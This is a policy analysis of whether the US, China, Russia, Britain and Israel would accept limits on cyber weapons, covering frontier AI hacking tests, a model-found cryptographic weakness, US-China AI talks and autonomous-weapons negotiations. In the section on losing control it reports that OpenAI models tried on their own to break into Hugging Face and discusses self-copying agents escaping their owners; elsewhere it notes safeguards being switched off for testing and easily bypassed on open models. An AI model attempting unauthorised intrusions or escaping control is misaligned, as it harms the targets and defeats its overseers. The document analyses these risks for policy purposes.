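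The article also examines six disruptive cyberattacks between 2007 and 2013. Four hit civilian targets, and Mazanec attributes these to Russia and Iran. The other two hit Syrian air defences and Iran's centrifuges, which Mazanec classes as military targets. The suspected attackers were Israel and the United States. Mazanec saw this as a sign that Western states might accept a rule protecting civilian targets. Six cases chosen by Mazanec cannot establish a general difference between Western and other states, and all predate NotPetya and the recent wars with Iran.

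Mazanec infers from the doctrines and investments of the United States, China and Russia that each expected to gain more from cyber warfare than from restricting it. This inference is the weakest step in the argument, because a government whose only objection to limits was the fear of complying alone would invest in the same way.

Mazanec expected any norms that took hold to restrain the use of cyber weapons better than their development. That prediction has held up so far, since the norms that states agreed at the United Nations in 2015 and the Obama–Xi pledge concern conduct rather than development. The first limits on chemical weapons also covered use. A 1925 treaty banned their use in war but let states keep them, and in the Second World War the European powers held large stocks but did not use them on the battlefield.

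States eventually banned possession of chemical weapons in a 1993 convention with inspectors and strict deadlines. The United States and Russia, which had the largest declared stocks, both joined. By then chemical weapons mattered much less to their armed forces than nuclear and precision conventional weapons, so they lost far less by giving them up than they would lose today by giving up access to a rival's networks. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its entire declared stock. In 2018 Britain accused it of using a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury.

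## What AI tests and incidents imply for the willingness to accept limits

Offensive cyber capability is gaining military value, unlike chemical weapons when states banned them. During 2026, frontier models became able to break into well-protected test networks without human help and to find weaknesses in encryption that experts had missed. How a government should respond depends on who else has such models and how long it can expect to stay ahead.

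### Break-ins without a human

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds mock company networks and has frontier models attack them. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route to its target that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the route.

The institute then built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the hardest one, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the institute admitted that the speed of progress had surprised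 it.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers cannot get the same results. OpenAI had said in September that Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get access to its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

AISI also estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the length kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold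 in three years. Diplomats who spent those three years drafting a limit based on today's models would probably have to start again.

### Code-breaking and the reported pause

Most hacking relies on mistakes in programs. A flaw in the mathematics of encryption is more serious, because it affects every program that uses the method, even those that use it correctly.

Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, which lets one computer check who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. The scheme depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that anyone who could efficiently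 find a certain symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether finding one was feasible. One of the model's agents made the idea work, although another dismissed it as infeasible.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody had deployed the scheme. Its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com.

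The Anthropic researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Governments have traditionally needed mathematicians with rare skills for such attacks, and any of the five states could easily afford $100,000, so access to the model may now be the scarcest resource. People still have to check the results. In a second project, the model took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct.

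On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly told the US government, consulted it about what to disclose, and withheld their methods. They also moved up the replacement of their own encryption to the first half of 2027.

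*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, and intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of a *New York Times* story, adds that the NSA reportedly wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

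According to Barrett (2026), *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA disputed these reports on 8 December. In their statement, the companies did not mention a pause and endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

If the NSA did make the request, it may have wanted to give defenders time, keep the weakness secret from China, or exploit it first, since the agency both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. Its public conduct counts against the last reason. On 2 December it urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, which protects networks from the weakness. But the agency could still read any messages it had recorded before the move, because new encryption does not protect old copies.

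The American labs told their government about the weaknesses before they told the public, much as Chinese companies must report software flaws to theirs. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than people knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, Washington will accept a limit on AI capability when it applies to companies, stays secret and leaves the government fully informed. An international treaty would probably lack all three features.

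### How far behind China is

China's best-known models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested one of the strongest, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and compared it with leading American models and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results. The exploit test used 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages.

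| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average exploit score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws, out of 41, turned into full control of the target | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed, out of 32, in The Last Ones | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the best American model succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing, whereas the testers had to disable the American models' safeguards to measure their capabilities.

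The gap looks smaller when measured in time. AISI found that on short, narrow hacking tasks the open Chinese models matched American models released four or five months earlier. Overall, it estimates that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind across five fields, including cyber. These estimates come from the governments of the United States and its close ally. They cover only models that Chinese companies have released, and China's intelligence agencies may have better models.

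The difference in computing power is larger. In November the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. This suggests that China would struggle to match the largest American training runs, although the estimate compares only two sites, not the two countries' total computing power.

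American officials attribute part of China's progress to distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

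The Decoder suggests that distillation could also explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a rival that trained on its models' answers would get few examples of that skill. This is only a hypothesis, and a shortage of computing power might explain the gap just as well. If distillation is the cause, companies can slow the spread of hacking skill without a treaty by filtering their models' answers.

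### Cheap tools and ordinary weaknesses

The public effects of AI on hacking come mostly from cheaper models. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 3 November of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws AI was helping to uncover. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

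According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers take software that security testers wrote to probe their clients' networks and connect it to a cheap open model or to illegally resold access to a commercial one. The resulting agents search quickly and exhaustively and cost little to run. One such tool, Artex, reportedly played a part in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI says criminals and state-sponsored groups both use it. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness and thought good basic security would prevent nearly all of these attacks. The agents are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, though later versions may not be.

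Software makers are finding and fixing far more flaws. The Linux kernel project fixed more than 1,000 in October alone. Clubic, a French technology site, reported that the number recorded worldwide in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. It also reported that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, a share that has barely changed, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

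AI has spread ordinary hacking skill widely, while the ability to break hardened networks or weaken encryption remains with a few American companies and their partners. These two facts affect governments' incentives differently.

### What is known about the five states' own use

American companies run many of the models that foreign hackers use, so they can see some of the hacking. Dubber and Lazar (2025) collect several of the companies' findings in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. Russian and Chinese units used language models to sort stolen mailboxes, translate documents and outline network structures. Google saw Chinese hackers ask its Gemini model how to gain higher privileges and move through a network, then use the answers in live intrusions.

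In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for a handful of decisions. Some of the passwords listed in the model's findings did not work.

The clearest Russian case is cruder. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian military hackers known as APT28. The malware sent plain-language requests to a Chinese open model hosted by an American company and ran the commands that came back, so Russia didn't need a frontier model of its own.

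The United States, Britain and Israel have published no comparable account of AI in a hacking operation. The NSA wants access to all the leading models, and Israel's defence ministry used Microsoft's AI and cloud services until the company withdrew some of them, but neither fact shows how their hackers use the technology. No foreign company can watch American operators as closely as OpenAI and Anthropic can watch Chinese ones, so the lack of published accounts is weak evidence about who uses AI most.

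### Why AI could make governments hold on harder

A leading state would give up more by accepting limits now than it would have two years ago, because its best models can do things that its rivals' released models cannot. President Trump has said that the United States leads China and all others in AI "and will continue to do so". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this remark as evidence that the country sees itself in a race.

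A country that is behind worries instead that a limit will keep it in second place. Whether it would depends largely on the form of the limit. A freeze on computing power would lock in China's present disadvantage, whereas a ceiling on any model's hacking ability would let China catch up after the United States reached it. The two countries would therefore probably favour different designs, even if both wanted a limit.

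Governments would also struggle to agree on their relative AI capabilities. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was falling behind the other.

Hacking ability also tends to come with general programming skill, so any government that removed hacking ability from its models would expect slower software development and weaker defence. Kimi K3 complicates this argument, since its general ability was well ahead of its exploit skill. A model can therefore gain general ability without gaining as much exploit skill, perhaps because of its training data. Even so, Kimi K3 got halfway through a simulated attack on a company network.

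A treaty cannot rely on safeguards, because they can be separate from the model. AISI turned them off to get its results. An inspector could confirm that a company's public service refuses to write exploits and still not know whether a military agency runs the same model without those safeguards.

Dubber and Lazar argue that states will also want military AI agents that can plan and carry out attacks on their own, to threaten rivals' electricity, fuel and water. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed one. They argue that a weaker state might build such an agent to retaliate automatically if an enemy killed its leaders or cut it off from the internet. That state would have reason to deploy the agent before testing it fully. Hacking has a poor record as a means of coercion, so these threats may achieve less than governments expect, but the expectation alone could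 keep them from signing a limit.

### Why AI could make them let go

The first reason for a government to reconsider its resistance to limits is that its enemies no longer need to be states. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in August that hospitals and water plants had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* explains that users can easily bypass an open model's safeguards because no company controls access to it.

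This gives governments a much stronger reason to limit the spread of capable models than to limit their own agencies. If Norland disbanded its hackers, a ransomware gang with an open model would carry on, and Norland would have lost one means of disrupting it, the kind Britain used against LockBit. A rule on publishing model weights would address the danger more directly, though it could not recall weights already downloaded. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "irreversible".

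AI also threatens agencies' secret stores of exploits. In 2017 the RAND Corporation studied about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders independently found about 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws in a year, and that an exploit lasted almost seven years on average. At that rate an agency with 100 exploits would lose about six a year to outside discovery. Nobody has published a new estimate since AI began to uncover flaws in bulk. If the annual rate rose to 50 per cent, the same agency would lose half its store within a year, and would sacrifice much less by promising to give the store up.

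But an agency with access to the best models can quickly refill its store of exploits. Its advantage lies in the model and the computers that run it, and it may guard those as closely as it once guarded the exploits. An agency with a large old store and no frontier model has more reason to bargain. Agencies also use methods that don't depend on secret flaws. Volt Typhoon mostly used stolen passwords, and the recent attacks in Britain used weaknesses that the victims could have fixed.

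Governments may also expect any lead to be brief. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage could quickly erode an advantage in AI, and the fear that China might steal American code-breaking research shows that officials take this possibility seriously. The lag of four to seven months means that others soon match what an American model could do when it appeared. But the American lead can last for years even though each ability spreads quickly, because by then the United States usually has a better model.

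A final reason to accept limits is fear of losing control. Dubber and Lazar argue that a runaway cyber agent would be more dangerous than a runaway drone, because a drone eventually runs out of fuel while software can copy itself and keep going. According to The Decoder, OpenAI models tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which fended them off with some effort. Agents that spread beyond their owners' control could cause the shared catastrophe on which Aarne and Petrie's model of an AI agreement depends. One failed intrusion is much less serious than such a catastrophe, and it may lead governments to prefer better containment of their own agents over a shared limit.

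According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, high-level concern rose in both Washington and Beijing after the release of Mythos in April. But governments can be concerned about a technology and still want more of it.

### The treaty model with AI added

The hypothetical treaty between Norland and Sudland illustrates how these pressures can combine. In the original model, undetected cheating (T) was worth 5, mutual restraint (R) 3, unlimited competition (P) 1 and complying alone −4. Norland refused to sign because it needed a 50% chance of catching Sudland cheating and had only a 20% chance.

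AI can change more than one of these numbers, but the required chance of detection is still (T − R)/(T − P).

| What AI changes | Required chance of detection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 | Norland refuses, because Sudland would cheat |
| Competition is worth 4 to the leader | (5 − 3)/(5 − 4) = 2, which is impossible | The leader refuses even with perfect inspection |
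| Competition is worth 0 to both | (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4 | Norland still refuses, because 0.4 is above 0.2 |
| Competition is worth 0 to both, undetected cheating 7 | (7 − 3)/(7 − 0) = 0.57 | Cheating is harder to deter than before AI |

In the second row, the wish to keep an advantage is enough to prevent a treaty. In the third, both states suffer from criminals and from each other, so both want a treaty more than before, but the fear of complying alone still stops them. A 0.2 chance of detection would be enough only if competition were worth −5, which is worse than complying while the other side cheats, so a shared danger would have to be extreme to produce a treaty without better detection.

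The fall from 1 to 0 does make it easier for a government to accept limits when it is unsure whether its rival would cheat. Norland previously needed to think Sudland was at least 67 per cent likely to comply. That threshold is now about 52 per cent, because staying out has become less attractive.

The last row reflects the possibility that AI makes secret cheating more rewarding. A state that kept a frontier model for hacking while its rival gave one up could find and exploit flaws far faster than the rival could repair them. AI might also make cheating easier to detect if the agents were noisy, or harder if they became stealthier.

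Whether a lead is too brief to justify refusing a treaty depends on how long the treaty would last. Suppose competition is worth 4 to Norland while it leads and 1 afterwards, and a treaty is worth 3 throughout. Norland will then prefer competition only if it expects to lead for more than two-thirds of the treaty's life. A government that expects each new model to renew its lead will think it easily meets this condition.

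### Which effect is stronger in each state

The evidence points fairly firmly towards greater US reluctance to accept limits. The United States has the strongest models and far more computing power, its president promises to stay ahead, and its main signals intelligence agency wants access to every leading model. It has also become more exposed to attack, but so far it has responded with faster repairs, new encryption and pressure on its own companies, none of which requires it to give up a hacking tool.

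The softening effect is stronger in Britain. Hostile states were behind 200 attacks on its critical infrastructure in the first five months of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on such targets within two years. Britain also depends on American companies for the strongest models. These facts are good evidence that it would benefit from limits on the spread of dangerous models, but weak evidence that it would accept limits on GCHQ, which could use the same models to pursue the attackers.

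AI probably makes China keener on some limits and more hostile to others. This is an inference from China's position, since nobody outside knows how its intelligence agencies weigh the matter. In July it asked the United Nations for "a barrier" on frontier models, and a cap on capability would restrain American companies first. But a limit on computing power would preserve China's disadvantage, and a ban on publishing model weights would fall mainly on Chinese companies. Chinese hackers have also shown that they can use an American model for espionage, so China would gain something from American progress even without matching it.

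Russia has less to lose from a cap on frontier models because it makes none of the leading ones. But it has a reason to oppose limits on the spread of cheap open models, which suit its experienced hackers and the many criminal gangs it tolerates. There is little direct evidence beyond one piece of malware and some older reports from American companies.

Israel's case is the hardest to judge. Hostile incidents there tripled in the year to June 2026, but the country was at war for part of that year, and the count does not show how much of the rise was due to AI. Israel told the United Nations that AI strengthens defence as well as attack, which suggests that it would resist a cap. No public evidence shows how much Israel's own hackers depend on AI.

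## What the five governments have offered and refused on AI

Estimates of what each government would gain or lose from AI limits are partly guesswork, but in the autumn of 2026 all five had to respond to actual proposals, some on AI in general and others on weapons. None was about hacking alone, so the responses are indirect evidence about cyber limits, but they are also less influenced by the long dispute over Russia's cyber treaty.

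### A promise about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, suggests that China echoed this agreement when it said, in its account of a later summit, that AI "must be kept under human control".

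The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country may still use AI to watch for missiles, choose targets or advise a president who has ten minutes to respond. A leader who approves whatever the software recommends has technically kept control. Outsiders also can't verify the promise, because a launch system that waits for a human looks much like one that doesn't.

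The two governments made the promise anyway, probably because it required them to give up so little. The United States had already made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022. China's leaders keep their nuclear forces under close political control and had no obvious wish to let a machine control them. Neither side would have been at a disadvantage if it kept the promise and the other broke it.

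### A line for AI emergencies

President Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The May summit led to a council on trade, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and economic officials handled much of the later talks on AI as well. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the September summit. In those meetings the American side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

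*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the Washington summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, but late that night the White House published one. The two countries had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical versions of the pledge. The American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout.

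The two sides left the practical details open. Berkowitz writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough for the channel and what each government would tell the other. Neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

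Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, which may stop an accident from turning into a conflict, and not arms control. They would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no enforcement or verification. Lonergan, writing as Erica Borghard, co-wrote the 2018 article that recommended such measures for cyberspace.

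The channel would work best for companies' accidents and worst for the state programmes that a capability limit would restrict. Suppose an AI agent built by a company in Norland escapes from a test and starts breaking into hospitals in Sudland. Norland has good reason to call, since Sudland might otherwise mistake the break-ins for an attack. But suppose Norland's intelligence service sent the agent to read a ministry's email, and it spread further than intended. Calling would mean admitting to spying, so Norland may keep quiet and hope that Sudland doesn't notice.

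The channel also has few drawbacks beyond possible embarrassment, so states that fear others will cheat and states that want to stay ahead can both accept it.

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before their release and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The dialogue had still not taken place a week later, and on 19 November Trump and Xi discussed the subject themselves in Shenzhen. Accounts of that summit mention the presidents' conversation but no separate session of officials, so it is uncertain whether the promised dialogue took place in November.

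### "Minimum guardrails" and maximum chips

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, BigGo Finance reports.

Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters report). Later in the same interview he described a narrower agreement, that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own target as long as a person had launched the operation, which the broader version would rule out.

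Neither version would restrict much hacking. An officer who tells an AI agent to break into a foreign ministry has been involved in the decision, even if the agent then does most of the work unsupervised. Much hacking is also espionage by civilian agencies, which is not a military operation.

Bessent also said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips.

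Export controls on chips are a capability limit that the United States writes, applies to China but not to itself, and can lift whenever it likes. American officials therefore have no general objection to limiting what a state's AI can do. Their policy fits a wish to keep an advantage, but fear of unequal compliance would lead to the same policy, since officials could reply that chip controls are the only limit they can enforce without trusting Beijing. If China offered verified limits in return for chips, the American response would show which motive was behind the policy, but neither government has publicly proposed such a trade.

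The two presidents also disagree about wider rules. In Shenzhen Trump opposed global regulation that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A White House adviser had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, two months after China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Xi's requests suit a country that is behind in AI, because talks about rules give it a say over technology that American companies dominate. They would also constrain China little, since coordination and human control, as Xi describes them, do not require Chinese laboratories to admit inspectors.

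In February 2026, Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, had endorsed 20 non-binding principles. Britain endorsed them, but the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries carried on.

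### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The clearest recent test of binding limits concerned autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which the parties can add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus and last adopted a new protocol in 2003.

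On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on "an instrument" under this convention. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

Delegates then met in Geneva from 16 November to consider two proposed timetables. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee proposed 30 days over two years. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Diplomats had expected trouble over whether observers such as the European Union could speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU* (Løvold, 2026).

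Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the closed sessions.

| Stage | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Chair's draft, October | Negotiate and complete a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
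| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, by consensus |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument, by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions |

After the majority had given up the promise of a treaty, Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the final text has government experts work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether it should be binding.

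The United States wanted voluntary norms. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), diplomats told *The Guardian* that American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept while Russia filibustered. Løvold, however, describes both countries as chipping away at the text. The American delegation did not need to be obstructive, since Russia was already blocking what the Americans did not want.

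Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that Israel opposed setting any timetable for a binding instrument, which was consistent with its October vote.

The United Kingdom was not among the five opponents in that vote, but it did not join the 50 states, including France and Germany, that called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny lists it among the countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. That list may blur some differences, since it also includes France and Germany, which had asked for the mandate a month earlier. Britain's inclusion is more believable because the country has long held that the existing law of war is enough.

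China was open to a new protocol, which put it closer to the majority than any of the other four governments. But in papers submitted to earlier sessions, it defined "unacceptable" weapons narrowly, as those that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what humans expect. Few armies would want a weapon that met all these conditions, so China could support a ban on such weapons and continue with almost everything its own companies are building.

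### How far autonomous weapons are a guide to cyber

Autonomous weapons and hacking tools pose a similar inspection problem. Two drones with identical hardware may run different software, so that one waits for an operator's approval and the other attacks on its own, and an update can turn the first into the second after an inspection. In Jurist's account, the dispute over a treaty on autonomous weapons was mainly about whether the existing law of war is sufficient. Russia said it was and wanted humanitarian concerns balanced against defence interests. Neither argument depends on the fear that other states would cheat, although that fear would be a reasonable objection to such a treaty.

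The weapons talks also help to separate motives that are hard to tell apart in cyberspace. A limit on hacking tools would deprive a government of much of its intelligence, but a rule that a human must approve a drone's targets would take away almost none. The wish to protect espionage therefore cannot explain why the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding mandate on weapons. A broader reluctance to accept rules on useful military technology explains it better, and presumably applies to hacking as well.

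In July, Russia called for binding rules on cyberspace, but four months later it would not accept the word "negotiate". It probably decides case by case, according to who would lose most, since a government that believed in binding rules on principle would hardly refuse to discuss one. Russia uses drones daily in Ukraine, so a limit on them would affect it immediately, while its outline for cyber rules would let its own hackers keep their tools. A Russian diplomat could still defend both positions by arguing that the law of war was made for physical attacks such as drone strikes, not for the deletion of data.

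The comparison is weaker in other respects. Autonomous weapons leave wreckage and witnesses, so violations are easier to see than hidden access to a power company's network. Armies use them mostly in war, while intelligence services hack every day. And the Geneva proposals concerned prohibitions and restrictions on weapons whose legal definition is still unsettled, so opposition to them does not show how a government would respond to a narrow ban, such as one on cyberattacks on hospitals.

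### Would the Manchester Compact reach GCHQ?

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction could be near. In the text, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain promises to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

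Britain has not published terms, so any judgement about how they would affect its offensive programme is provisional. Human oversight would be the easiest commitment for it to accept. Staff at GCHQ and the National Cyber Force already need legal authority for their operations, so a rule requiring a person to approve each operation would change little unless it also covered the steps an AI agent takes afterwards.

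A duty to disclose incidents could matter more. If it covered governments' own agencies, Britain might have to reveal that one of its AI hacking agents had gone out of control. If it covered only companies, the agencies would lose nothing and would learn more about the models they use. Independent checks also raise the question of whether agencies would be bound. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for their hacking ability, but these tests show the government what a model can do without preventing an agency from using it.

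The most likely outcome is a compact that does not restrict the British programme. Burnham spoke of human control and self-improving AI, which concern what machines might do without permission, whereas state hackers act on orders. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, and such principles are usually voluntary. If the final text did cover intelligence agencies, Britain would probably struggle to get it through the G20, whose members include the United States, China and Russia, but not Israel.

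Still, the proposal goes further than the US–China channel, since Britain would be offering independent checks, a modest form of verification. Britain depends on American companies for the strongest models, so it has less to lose from outside scrutiny of them than the United States does.

### Proposals with inspectors

Some people outside government want much stricter agreements. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, urging governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. One suggested prohibition would cover the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure by hacking. That would address criminals and accidents, but an intelligence service could claim to comply if it kept control of the agent it released.

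The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears advanced AI could cause human extinction, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Members would cap the amount of computation anyone may use to train a model, ban some kinds of research, and track AI chips to check that nobody exceeds the cap. None of the five governments has accepted a binding, verified limit of this kind on cyber capability. The institute concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

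James Lewis, an American specialist who served as rapporteur to several of the UN's expert groups on cyber, took the opposite view in *Multilateral Agreements to Constrain Cyberconflict* (2010). He argued that a traditional arms control treaty would not work for cyber weapons, partly because nobody could verify it, and that states should develop norms of behaviour instead. His argument applies easily to the use of AI for hacking, since the model is software and the work happens out of sight. It is less convincing for training, because frontier models need huge data centres to train.

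The difference matters a great deal to a state that fears unequal compliance, because it affects whether inspectors can catch a cheat before the cheating pays off. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a violation. Someone who needs one month to write a forbidden exploit will be caught in time only 10 per cent of the time. A secret training run that takes a year gives the inspectors twelve chances, and the probability that they find it before it ends is

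1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

In the Norland model, a treaty needed at least a 0.5 chance of detection. The chance is well below that for the exploit and well above it for the training run. So Norland could refuse a ban on exploits and still sign a cap on training, without trusting Sudland any more than before.

The chance of detection depends on how long a secret training run has to last. Inspectors with the same monthly chance of finding it would need about seven months to reach a 50 per cent chance overall, and would have only a 27 per cent chance if better methods cut the run to three months. A training cap might therefore become harder to enforce as AI research advances, even if the chip-tracking worked as planned.

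A training cap would also leave existing models in place. An agency could keep using copies of the OpenAI models that broke through the British institute's hardest test network, with far fewer chips than it took to train them. The cap would hold hacking ability near its current level and keep China at its present disadvantage.

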